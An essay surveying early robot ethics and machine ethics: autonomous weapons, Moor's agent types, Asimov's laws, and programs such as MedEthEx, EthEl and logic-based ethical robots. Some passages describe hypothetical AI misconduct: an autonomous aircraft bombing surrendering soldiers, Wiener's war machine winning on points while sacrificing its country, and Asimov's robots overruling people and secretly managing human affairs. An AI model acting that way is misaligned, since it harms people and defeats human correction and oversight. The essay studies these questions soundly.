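# Should machines make life-and-death decisions? The early proposals in robot ethics and machine ethics

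## What was proposed, and why did the question arise?

Robot ethics and machine ethics are branches of applied philosophy concerned with machines that act without a person steering them. Robot ethics is the study of how people ought to design, use and take responsibility for robots. Machine ethics is the attempt to give machines some ability to take moral considerations into account when they act. Both took shape between about 2000 and 2012, and much of their early literature is about whether people may hand life-and-death decisions to a machine. Some researchers proposed building moral reasoning into machines, including armed robots. Others replied that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what such machines did, or that people must never delegate killing, however well the machine performs.

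In the best-known military example, from *Killer Robots*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagined an uncrewed aircraft, run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signalled their surrender. He ruled out a targeting error or confused orders. The machine had full information and had reasons for the attack, perhaps a calculation that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked who should be tried when a machine does it.

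*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) used driverless trains as a civilian example. Philosophers had argued since 1967 about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless the driver steers it onto a branch line, where it will kill one. By 2006, driverless trains ran at airports and were spreading to city metros. Suppose such a train runs out of control, and its sensors show five workers on one track and a child on the other. Trains at the time could not take this into account, which raised the question of whether engineers should make them able to.

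The two cases raise different parts of the question. The train case is mainly about whether anyone can build moral reasoning into a machine, and the bombing is about who is responsible for the harm. In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Asaro (2006) similarly distinguished the ethical systems inside robots from the ethics of the people who design and use them, and added a third topic, how people treat robots. Answering one part of the question does not settle the other. A machine with excellent moral reasoning might still kill the wrong people and leave nobody to blame, while an artillery shell has no moral reasoning but people know which officer ordered the shot.

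### The basic concepts

The word "autonomous" causes much confusion because writers on the subject used it in at least three senses. Weapons makers often used it in a weak sense, for example to describe a fire-and-forget missile that steers itself or pursues its target with nobody guiding it after launch. Sparrow thought such weapons raised no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons. "Autonomous" can also describe a machine that learns from experience, revising its stored picture of the world until its makers can no longer predict in detail what it will do. Philosophers use the word in a more demanding sense, for an agent that governs itself. Such an agent acts for ends that it has in some sense chosen, so its acts belong to it and not to whoever made it or sent it out. The term "autonomous weapon" now usually means a weapon that selects and attacks targets without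 further human action once someone has activated it. A machine can fit that definition without learning anything or governing itself in the philosopher's sense.

A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong and be held to account for it. Most adults are moral agents, while infants and hammers are not. Something that is not a moral agent can cause harm without being responsible for it. Nobody blames a toaster that catches fire, for example, though its designers may be at fault. Allen and colleagues used that comparison but noted that a complicated machine's blamelessness does little to protect the people it might hurt. When a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible either, philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The usual proposed remedy is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each use of force before it happens.

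The military side of the debate also uses four terms from the law and practice of war. An anti-aircraft missile battery at the edge of a village can illustrate them.

- **Discrimination** requires an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians. The attacker may aim at the battery and its crew, but not at the villagers. The law also protects a crewman who has surrendered.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military advantage sought. Destroying the battery might justify some risk to one farmhouse. It would hardly justify levelling the village.
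- **Military necessity** permits only the force that a legitimate military aim requires, so it gives no licence to go on bombing a battery that already lies in ruins.
- **Rules of engagement** are the orders that tell a force when, where and how it may use weapons on a given mission. They can be stricter than the law: a commander may forbid any strike within a kilometre of houses.

Engineers were already working on recognition problems like spotting a missile launcher, but it is much less clear how a program could make a judgement such as weighing a farmhouse against an air defence.

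### Moor's four kinds of machine

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, classified machines by how ethics enters into what they do, and the field went on to use his classification. He published it in 2006 in "The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics" and restated it in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) and in a magazine article, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). In the later pieces he wrote "robot ethics" for what most others called machine ethics.

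An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example was the small robot jockeys that replaced enslaved young boys as camel racers in Qatar. The robots had no ethics built into them, but replacing the boys did some good. Moor was willing to count even a watch, if it gets its owner to appointments on time.

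An *implicit ethical agent* has safety or honesty built into its design. A cash machine checks the balance, pays out the right sum and often caps the daily withdrawal. An automatic pilot keeps an aircraft safe. The designers did the ethical thinking beforehand, and the machine contains no representation of it. A machine can also have implicit vices, as when a virus makes a home computer send spam.

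An *explicit ethical agent* represents moral considerations and reasons with them. In the 2011 anthology *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson spelled out Moor's comparison with chess. A chess program represents the board, identifies the legal moves, and scores each by how much it helps achieve checkmate. An explicit ethical agent would likewise represent the situation, identify the available actions, and score each by an ethical theory. Moor's own example was a robot that distributes aid after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina and decides whom to help first. In 2007 he called such machines futuristic.

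A *full ethical agent* also has the features people usually attribute to one another: consciousness, free will, and intentionality, which is the capacity to have thoughts about things. The standard example is a normal adult human.

Moor wanted researchers to aim at the explicit kind. He thought full agents were too ambitious a target, at least for the time being, and that to stop at implicit ones was "to be content with too little". The designers of a cash machine can list in advance nearly everything it might do and attach a safeguard to each item, but the designers of a robot that looks after an old person at home cannot. When the robot meets a situation nobody foresaw, such as a promise to the person that conflicts with her safety, it needs some way of working out which consideration weighs more. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher and co-editor of the anthology, added that people will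 accept a machine as ethical only if it can justify what it did by a principle they can understand, which a machine with no principles represented in it cannot do.

The boundaries between Moor's four categories are not always sharp. Moor conceded that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree, and Anderson and Anderson reported the view that a neural network trained on moral cases falls between the two. Such a network contains no stated principle, but no programmer decided its verdicts one by one either. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argued that Moor's weaker agents are not agents at all, which seems right at least for the watch. The scheme has lasted nonetheless, and Czyszczoń (2025) assessed how well its four categories serve regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

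### How the two fields came about

The worry is older than both robot ethics and machine ethics. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, set it out in the journal *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common assumption that people can always correct a machine they have made. Machines work faster than people, so a person may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished. Criticism then comes too late to matter, as when a driver brakes after the car has hit a wall. An off switch therefore helps only if the operator learns in time that it should be used.

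Wiener had some evidence that machines could outperform their makers. Programs that learned to play checkers were beating their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He argued that a machine for "push-button war" would have to be trained on war games, because humanity might not survive enough real nuclear wars to supply the experience. If the game's scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but sacrificed the country. Wiener raised two dangers that return in the later literature on weapons, speed and a badly stated goal, but he did not propose giving the machine morals.

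That idea got its name in 1987, when the science writer M. Mitchell Waldrop published *A Question of Responsibility* in *AI Magazine*. The article opens with the three laws that Isaac Asimov devised for the robots in his fiction. Waldrop argued that intelligent machines will embody values and purposes whether or not their programmers intend it, so people should think about those values openly. He suggested that the world might need "a theory and practice of machine ethics". Few people took up the suggestion at once. The main exception was the philosopher Peter Danielson, who in 1992 published a book on "virtuous robots" that played simple games against one another.

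Robot ethics began in Italy. The roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word "roboethics" in 2002, according to *The Pransky interview*, a profile of him, and in January 2004 he chaired the first symposium under that name, in Sanremo. Veruggio and Operto (2010), in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, described a two-day meeting where roboticists and scholars of the humanities set out to found a new applied ethics, concerned with human conduct. In *Roboethics*, Veruggio (2010) also noted an underlying technical problem: once robots learn, there are theoretical and practical limits to how far anyone can explain, predict and control what they do.

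The founding event of machine ethics was a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, held in Arlington, Virginia, the year after Sanremo. AAAI (2005) listed Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen as co-chairs. The mood was practical, and the papers AAAI published from the meeting included a plan for a mobile robot guided by utilitarian principles, the "Utilibot", and a proposal to make robots ethical using deontic logic, the formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. In the summer of 2006, the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published both Moor's classification and the article by Allen, Wallach and Smit.

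Books followed quickly. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines*, usually dated 2009, surveyed ways to build moral reasoning into a computer. Ronald Arkin's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, also published in 2009, applied the idea to weapons. The Andersons' anthology came out in 2011, and *Robot Ethics*, a collection edited by Patrick Lin, Keith Abney and George Bekey, followed in 2012.

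### Why armed robots became the central case

The early civil literature used mild examples, such as driverless trains and a robot that reminds a patient to take her pills. Armed robots became the central case because armed forces were already paying for them. Sparrow reported the Pentagon's estimate that it had invested over $3 billion in uncrewed aircraft between 1990 and 2000 and would spend about $4 billion in the following decade. The Predator, a modified surveillance drone, had fired missiles in Afghanistan, and one survey counted four types of uncrewed combat aircraft in production and seven more in development. These aircraft were attractive because no soldier dies when one is shot down, and planners expected them to be cheaper than crewed aircraft. Armed robots also differ morally from driverless trains, because killing may be their purpose, while a death caused by a train means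 something has gone wrong.

The Predator could do much of its own flying, but a person decided when to fire, so it was not yet an autonomous weapon. Two American programmes on Sparrow's list were designed for more autonomy. The Air Force's Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was a small turbine-powered munition that would search an area of 33 square miles with laser radar, identify targets such as missile launchers and armoured vehicles, choose among three warhead configurations to suit the target, and attack. On paper, it fully meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. The Army's far larger Future Combat Systems programme aimed to replace the main battle tank with a network of vehicles, sensors and artillery light enough to travel by transport plane. Many of its parts, perhaps all, would be able to work without a crew. Press reports described a "robot army" that would be ready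 by 2012.

LOCAAS never entered service, and the Defense Department cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009. Anyone who took Sparrow's list as a forecast of what armies would field by 2012 was misled. He was relying on published military plans, which tend to be optimistic.

Sparrow's case for taking the matter seriously did not depend on those two projects. When he contacted the manager of Future Combat Systems, the manager quickly insisted that a human operator would approve any decision to fire. Sparrow doubted that such a promise could last. Combat, especially in the air, was becoming so fast that a person might not have time to decide. The radio link between operator and robot is vulnerable, and an enemy will jam or attack it early. And once one country fields weapons that need no approval, its rivals have a strong incentive to do the same. He also questioned how much the approval matters.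 A fighter pilot who fires at an icon on a screen, which a computer has labelled hostile, makes the final decision but relies on the machine for nearly everything that decision is based on. These arguments about incentives show only that governments face pressure to remove human approval, which they can choose to resist.

### The positions

One of three broad answers was to build ethics into the machines. The Andersons, Wallach and Allen held that autonomous machines were coming anyway, and that machines able to take moral considerations into account would be safer than those that could not. Arkin took this idea furthest by designing an "ethical governor", a software component that would check each lethal action before a robot carried it out and block the impermissible ones.

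Another answer was to keep humans making the decisions. Some contributors to the Andersons' anthology were uncomfortable with machines that make ethical decisions themselves. Susan Leigh Anderson, who did want such machines eventually, recommended starting with programs that only advise people. Allen and colleagues said that people should intervene more in computers' decisions if there turned out to be clear limits to building or managing artificial moral agents. The political scientist Charles Rubin (2011) was more sceptical, asking in *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* whether any good can come of making robots more responsible so that people can be less so.

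The remaining answer was to prohibit autonomous weapons, or at least restrict them by treaty. Sparrow concluded that deploying them would be unethical because nobody could justly be held responsible for what they did. Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation, reported around 2008 that Veruggio and other researchers wanted an international debate that would lead to the regulation of robot weapons, on the model of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Both positions reflected an older idea that computers should not make certain decisions, however well they might make them. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had argued for this idea in the 1970s, and Moor had disputed it in 1979.

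Some people combined these answers. An engineer could want moral reasoning in a driverless train and also want a treaty against the robot bomber. The hard disagreement was over whether a good enough machine would settle the matter, or whether no improvement in the machine could.

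## How was moral reasoning to be built into a machine?

The best-known moral rules for machines come from fiction. Isaac Asimov worked out three laws of robotics with his editor, John W. Campbell, in 1940 and first published them in his short story "Runaround" in 1942. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. In the stories, engineers build the laws into every robot's brain, so a robot physically cannot break them.

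### Why Asimov's laws fail as engineering

Roger Clarke, an Australian computing consultant, asked whether Asimov's laws of robotics would work as a specification for real machines. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), a two-part article that ended in January 1994, he treated some 45 years of Asimov's fiction as a thought experiment and classified the ways the laws fail.

Many of the failures come from words whose meaning is unclear. In one story, a robot told to pull a control bar "firmly" is so much stronger than a person that it bends the bar and ruins the mechanism. "Harm" is harder to define. A mind-reading robot works out that unwelcome news hurts people, so it tells them whatever they want to hear. "Human" may be the most dangerous word, because whoever defines it decides whom the First Law protects. Clarke noted that a definition might rest on skin colour, height or accent,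 and a robot with a narrow enough definition could kill people without breaking any of the laws.

Even with perfect definitions, a robot would have to compare harms, and the laws contain no method for doing so. In Asimov's first robot story, a robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her, which is itself a kind of injury. The First Law as written does not cover a terrorist who threatens many lives, and Asimov's later robots dealt with such cases by comparing the number of people who would be harmed. The law also does not distinguish an attacker from a victim, so a robot might have to restrain someone who is defending herself. Clarke also considered a dying patient who wants help to die so that his organs can save several others. He thought the practical solution was to keep robots out of the operating theatre.

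The laws can also leave a robot stuck. In "Runaround", a robot has a weak order to approach a dangerous spot and an unusually strong drive to protect itself. At a certain distance the two balance, and the robot runs in circles around the danger. The First Law alone can cause a deadlock when two people are in equal danger and the robot can save only one. Asimov's later robots choose at random in such cases, which ends the deadlock but gives no moral reason for the choice.

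The clause about inaction causes problems whether it is kept or removed. In one story, robots keep pulling workers away from brief and fairly harmless doses of radiation, so officials obtain some robots without the clause. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then let it fall, because nothing requires it to prevent the harm. Keeping the clause gives robots a standing reason to overrule people for their own good. By 1985 Asimov's robots had added a "Zeroth Law" that put humanity above any individual, and they were secretly managing human affairs.

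*Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) uses Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" to show a problem with obedience. In the story, bullies order a robot to dismantle itself. The Second Law requires it to obey, and it cannot defend itself without breaking the First Law.

Clarke tried to write down the further laws that the stories seem to assume. A robot must not act unless the laws govern its actions, and it must not help build a robot that is free of them. It also needs some rule about obeying robots that supervise it. As the list grew, there were more ways for the laws to conflict. He concluded that no set of rules could reliably constrain a robot's behaviour.

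The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Asimov needed the laws to go wrong because the failures gave him his plots, and he admitted he was relieved that their 61 words were ambiguous enough for one story after another. The stories do show that most of the work in following the laws is recognising a person, predicting an injury and comparing one injury with another, which the laws don't explain how to do. The First Law cannot guide an armed robot, because it forbids injuring people, which is what the robot is built to do.

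### Ethical theories as programs

James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, disliked the laws for a different reason. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips (1991) called them "laws for slaves". He wanted robots that behaved more like ethical people, so he went through the main families of moral philosophy and asked what a programmer would need to implement each one.

A consequentialist judges an action by its results. A consequentialist robot would need a way to describe the present situation, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict what each action would lead to, and a way to score the result. Prediction is extremely difficult, but only the scoring is ethics proper. Gips wrote most proposals for it as one formula:

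score = Σ wᵢ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the pleasure, happiness or other good that person i receives, and wᵢ is the weight given to person i. Utilitarians give everyone the same weight. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. A designer who cares about justice can raise the weights of people who are badly off. Suppose a robot has one dose of a painkiller, which would do 3 units of good for a fairly comfortable patient and 2 units for a patient whose life is much harder. With equal weights, the comfortable patient gets the dose. If the designer doubles the other patient's weight, that patient gets it, by 4 to 3.

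Gips thought this approach looked scientific but had a "tremendous problem of measurement", because nobody knows how to predict happiness in units that add up across people. The programmer must also decide who counts as a person. Gips's doubtful cases included fetuses, people in terminal comas, whales and robots.

Deontological theories judge actions by rules or duties and not only by results. Gips took as his example the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, which include "Don't kill", "Don't deceive" and "Keep your promise". Such rules are easier to write into a program than happiness is, but they can conflict, as when keeping a promise would cause someone pain. One answer, from the philosopher W. D. Ross in 1930, is to treat each rule as a prima facie duty, which binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. Gert's answer was that one may break a rule when an impartial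 rational person could advocate that the violation be publicly allowed. Gips found this reasonable but hard to program.

The third family, virtue ethics, concerns what sort of person to be. Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts, through practice and habit more than theory. Gips saw a resemblance to neural networks, which learn from training and contain no stated rules. He complained more broadly that philosophers had written whole books on ethical systems without working them out in enough detail for anyone to program them.

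By the mid-2000s Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach had named these options top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, and the names stuck. In a top-down design, the machine derives its actions from a theory or a set of principles, such as Asimov's laws, the weighted sum or Gert's rules. A bottom-up design starts from goals, feedback or examples, and the machine develops its standards from experience, somewhat as a child does. A hybrid design combines the two, for instance by fixing the duties in advance and learning from cases which duty should take priority. Principles can explain a decision, but broad ones give little guidance in a particular case and narrow ones conflict. Training copes better with detail, though the machine may pick up faults in its examples and be unable to give reasons.

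Wallach and Allen used this division in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, where they argued for beginning with partial morality. They put "operational morality", much like that of Moor's implicit agents, at the low end and full moral agency at the high end. In between is "functional morality", a machine's ability to detect some morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them. Since nobody could yet build a full moral agent, and perhaps nobody ever would, they saw functional morality as the realistic way to make increasingly autonomous machines safer. Allen later said that they had deliberately avoided prejudging what morality is. He thought philosophers' preference for hard cases hides how much people with different moral theories and religions agree in practice.

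The argument works best for machines that people are going to build anyway. Making an autonomous weapon partly moral will not much reassure someone who thinks nobody should build one.

### From adding up pleasure to learning a principle

Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson went furthest in turning these ideas into working programs, at first with Chris Armen. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) acknowledged that computing ethical beliefs might seem impossible, because people feel strongly about them and find them very hard to codify.

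Their simplest program, Jeremy, implements the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham. For each possible action, a user lists the people it would affect. For each person, the user enters the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure on a scale from 2 to −2, its duration in days, and its probability. The program then computes

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

and recommends the action with the highest total. Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to allow a late visit in a room with two patients. Allowing it has an even chance of giving one patient great pleasure for a day (2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1) and will probably annoy the other slightly (−1 × 1 × 0.8 = −0.8), so the total is 0.2. If refusing comes to −0.4, the program recommends the visit.

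The Andersons saw advantages in having a machine follow Bentham's theory. People tend to estimate when they should calculate, favor themselves and their friends, and overlook possible actions, and a program can avoid all three. But the Andersons did not think the theory was right, because it can require sacrificing one person for greater total happiness and it considers only future consequences, while what people deserve depends on what they have already done.

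Their second program, W.D., therefore followed Ross. It replaced the single quantity of pleasure with his seven prima facie duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs and not harming others. The user estimated how far each action satisfied or violated each duty, and the program compared weighted totals. But Ross had given no procedure for cases where the duties conflict, so any set of weights would have to come from another source.

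MedEthEx, a medical adviser, was the attempt to derive the missing procedure from cases. The team chose medicine because ethicists there had discussed many real cases and often agreed about them. They limited the program to one dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses the treatment a health-care worker recommends, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties are respect for the patient's autonomy, nonmaleficence (not harming the patient) and beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare). Each action gets a whole-number score from −2 to +2 for each duty, negative if it violates the duty and positive if it satisfies it.

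A patient might refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a life-threatening infection because he has an irrational fear of medicines. His refusal would not be fully autonomous, because a fully autonomous decision must be intentional, rest on sufficient understanding, and be free enough from outside pressure and from inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear. The scores below are illustrative and use the program's scale.

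| Duty | Try again | Accept refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Nonmaleficence | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Beneficence | +2 | −2 | +4 |

The program subtracts the scores for accepting from the scores for trying again, then checks the differences against a learned principle, which consists of sets of minimum values. Trying again scores much better on harm and only modestly worse on autonomy, so the program recommends it. If the patient instead refuses because of a settled religious conviction and understands that he may die, his decision is fully autonomous. The autonomy scores become −2 for trying again and +2 for accepting, the difference falls to −4, and the program recommends accepting his refusal.

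The team obtained the principle by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules. The program starts from the overly general hypothesis that every action is preferable to every other. Its trainers then supply cases where they know which action is preferable, and the same cases with the two actions swapped as false examples. The program adds and refines conditions until its rules cover all the true examples and none of the false ones. The dilemma, as the team represented it, has only 18 possible cases. From four of them and their reversals, the program reached a principle that gave the accepted answer in the other 14.

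In English, the principle is that a health-care worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and there is either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. The Andersons believed nobody had stated it explicitly before, and they took it as evidence that machine learning could help advance ethics.

Fourteen correct answers out of fourteen is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team took the right answers from one book's discussion of similar cases and assumed that bioethicists in general agreed with them. Much of the moral judgement also goes into the scores that the program compares, since someone must first decide that a fear is irrational or that the loss of a benefit is severe. MedEthEx produces these scores by asking the user questions about the patient and converting the answers into numbers. It then gives a recommendation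 with a justification, and the user decides what to do.

EthEl, a system for the care of old people, would itself act on the principle. Its task is to remind a patient to take a medicine and to decide when a refusal is serious enough to report. A doctor enters the time for the dose, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how many hours it would take for that harm to occur or that benefit to be lost. The duty scores then change as time passes. If a missed dose could do serious damage within a few hours, the scores soon reach the point where the principle favours a reminder, and later the point where it favours calling the doctor. If missing the dose would do no harm and lose little benefit, the patient can go on refusing it without interference.

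By 2010 this part of the design was running on Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao could walk to a patient, bring the medicine, talk, and notify the overseer by e-mail. Anderson and Anderson said that, to their knowledge, it was the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions. In their slightly different wording of the principle, a health-care robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever doing otherwise would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. This wording omits the condition that the decision is not fully autonomous, so the robot would now challenge the man with the religious conviction.

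A complete EthEl would have needed a more complicated principle. The Andersons imagined its day in a care home. It leaves its charging corner when its batteries are full, goes round offering to fetch drinks, breaks off to find a nurse for a resident in distress, delivers a medicine at ten o'clock, and returns to recharge when nothing else is more urgent. At each step it gives priority to the duty it would otherwise neglect most.

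In *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), Anderson, Anderson and colleagues looked back on the whole programme and described its aim as showing that ethics can be represented and computed. MedEthEx, the medical adviser, has had at least one successor. In *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues presented an algorithm from the Technical University of Munich that advises on a range of dilemmas in medical institutions, whereas MedEthEx covered one.

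### Proving that a robot will behave

MedEthEx earned trust by getting cases right. Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, did not think that was enough for a robot with power over life and death, because a machine that has passed every test so far can still fail the next one. Their paper *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006) proposed that robots should perform only actions that someone can prove permissible. A US Air Force laboratory paid for part of the work.

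People first choose an ethical code, which can be utilitarian, Kantian, religious or a mixture. They translate it into a deontic logic and add formulas about time, events and actions, along with facts about the robot's workplace, such as a hospital's floor plan. Programs called theorem provers then search for proofs that robots take only permissible actions and perform every obligatory one, subject to ties and conflicts. If the search is inconclusive, the robot stops and consults a person.

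Standard deontic logic can express that something ought to be the case, but not who ought to bring it about, and that matters when two robots share a ward. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore used a logic from the philosopher John Horty that has one operator for "this agent ought to see to it that P" and another for "this agent sees to it that P".

Their example is an intensive care unit in 2020, then well in the future. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. Robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs a very expensive medicine. R1 could end the first patient's life support without authorisation, to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise die. R2 could delay the painkiller to save the hospital money. There are four candidate codes:

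- J, a harsh utilitarian code, under which R1 ought to end life support.
- O, under which R2 ought not to delay the painkiller.
- J⋆, which includes J and adds that R2 ought to delay the painkiller.
- O⋆, which includes O and adds that R1 ought not to end life support.

The researchers also ranked the outcomes. The best is that both patients get proper care. Delaying the painkiller alone is bad, ending life support alone is worse, and doing both is worst. They then asked, for each code, whether the best outcome follows from it. The proof for O⋆ is short:

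1. Suppose that O⋆ is in force.
2. O⋆ includes O, so R2 ought not to delay the painkiller.
3. O⋆ also has the consequence that R1 ought not to end life support.
4. The robots do what they ought to do, so R1 keeps life support going and R2 gives the painkiller on time.
5. By the ranking, this is the best outcome.

No such proof exists for the other three codes. J and J⋆ direct the robots towards the harmful acts. O contains no instruction for R1, so although R1 might behave well under O, nobody could prove in advance that it would.

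The proof depends mainly on step 4, which is an assumption. Strictly, the step covers only "stringent" obligations, roughly those that a robot ought to see to it that it has. Bringsjord and colleagues left the proof that the obligations are stringent to a person working with an interactive reasoning program. The example does not show that a physical robot will do what its code requires or correctly identify the machine keeping the patient alive. The proof would remain valid even if R1 switched off the wrong device and the patient died. The goodness of O⋆ is also an input, since people wrote the prohibition into the code and ranked the outcomes. With four codes and two actions, the proof adds little to these inputs. The method would be more useful with a code of thousands of rules, where nobody could see by inspection that one robot had no instructions.

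A harder logical problem arises when somebody has already done wrong. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrated it with a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963:

1. Jones ought to perform a lifesaving operation.
2. It ought to be that, if Jones performs it, he tells the patient that he is going to.
3. If Jones does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he is going to.
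4. Jones does not perform it.

All four can be true together. Yet in standard deontic logic the first two imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and the last two imply that he ought not to. The logic has an axiom against contrary obligations, so the result is a contradiction. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that every action is permissible. A hospital robot will often work with people who have neglected a duty, and the researchers were trying to adapt and mechanise deontic logics that can handle such cases.

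They expected the method to run fast enough, because they estimated that a real application would need no more than four million formulas, and existing provers could already reason over sets of that size fairly quickly. But they admitted that the method is useless where people cannot state an ethical code. They strongly recommended against deploying robots in life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can express the governing principles in clear English or another natural language.

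Asimov's First Law is in clear English, and a footnote in their paper translates its ban on injury into formal logic: if x is a robot, y is a human and p would be injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p does not happen. The logic is exact, but it leaves "human" and "injurious" undefined, and the problems Clarke raised began with those terms.

### Learning verdicts without stated principles

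Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Ontario, tried doing without stated principles. In 2006 he trained a simple recurrent neural network on cases of killing and of allowing someone to die. This kind of network takes in a description piece by piece and keeps a trace of the earlier pieces. The cases differed in motives and consequences, and each was labelled acceptable or unacceptable. After training, the network gave plausible verdicts on many new cases. Training had adjusted its internal connections until similar cases produced similar verdicts, without anyone giving it a rule such as "killing in self-defence is acceptable".

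The experiment bears on a dispute in moral philosophy about whether good moral judgement depends on general principles. Particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, hold that it does not, and Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how this is possible. Guarini did not think his own network supported this view. People sometimes need to revise their moral verdicts, and they seem to need principles to do so, for example to say what makes two similar cases morally different. An engineer who leaves principles out is assuming that the original training cases were perfect. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini (2010) again doubted that such networks support Dancy's view.

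In 2005, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki of Hokkaido University in Japan proposed moving further away from expert principles by searching the web for what people had considered acceptable and using statistics to answer new questions. They reasoned that imitating millions of people is safer than obeying a few ethicists. But people may want better conduct from a robot than the average found on the web.

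### What people must supply first

None of these designs starts from nothing. They differ in which part of the moral work people do beforehand.

| Design | What people must supply | What the machine works out |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov's laws | Meanings for "human" and "harm", and a way to compare harms | Which orders to refuse and which dangers to prevent |
| Jeremy | The possible actions, the people affected, and figures for intensity, duration and probability | The action with the most net pleasure |
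| W.D. | A list of duties, their weights, and scores for each action | The action with the best weighted total |
| MedEthEx | Duties, a scale, solved cases, and answers about the patient | A principle for resolving conflicts, and advice in new cases |
| EthEl | The learned principle, and a doctor's figures for harm, benefit and time | When to remind the patient and when to call for help |
| The method of Bringsjord and colleagues | A code in formal logic, facts about the setting, and the assumption that robots comply | Whether a proof exists |
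| Guarini's network | Cases with verdicts, and a way to encode them | Verdicts on new cases |

The learning designs require less agreement among ethicists than the others do. Two ethicists who would never agree on a theory may still agree that the frightened patient deserves a second conversation, which is all MedEthEx needs. But Anderson and Anderson held that machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree about what is permissible. This limit and the advice from Bringsjord and colleagues about clear principles would together keep machines out of many of the decisions that people find hardest, even though both came from researchers who wanted to build moral machines.

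Even if people agreed about ethics, a machine would still need to get the facts right. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* pointed out that the field had not yet directly addressed how an ethical reasoner gets correct input. A robot has to work out which features of a situation matter and infer what the people around it believe and intend. In MedEthEx, a health-care worker at the bedside supplies that information. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which also relies on formal permissions and prohibitions, would have to get it from sensors. On a battlefield, for example, it would need to determine whether a man with a rifle is trying to surrender.

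## Did the moral machines work, and should they have been built?

The Andersons could check MedEthEx's answers against the verdicts of bioethicists. There is no comparable set of answers for a machine that has to handle more than one kind of dilemma, and philosophers disagree about which moral theory should supply one. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser had proposed a way around that disagreement in 2000, several years before MedEthEx, in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*. Allen had worked mostly on animal cognition. He told an interviewer for the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) that he began with the technical question of whether anyone could compute theories such as Kant's or Bentham's. He brought in Varner, an ethicist, because he was not one himself.

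### The Moral Turing Test

Their Moral Turing Test adapts the test that Alan Turing described in 1950, in which a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In their version, the judge may ask only about morality. The machine passes if judges do no better than chance. The judges only need to recognise how people talk about right and wrong, so nobody has to settle whether Kant or Bentham was right.

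Allen, Varner and Zinser saw problems with this. Judges might recognize a machine because its answers were better than a person's. How well people explain themselves is also a poor guide to how well they behave. They suggested a comparative version, in which the judge reads pairs of descriptions of what a person and a machine actually did, with the identifying details removed, and says which behaved less morally. The machine passes if judges do not pick it more often than the person.

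That still sets the standard at ordinary human behaviour, which may be bad. It also lets good deeds offset terrible ones. A machine could do better than the human in ninety-nine comparisons about returning wallets, do worse in one about shooting a prisoner, and still pass easily. A stricter pass mark would require the machine never to do worse, but the judges would still be measuring it against their own moral opinions.

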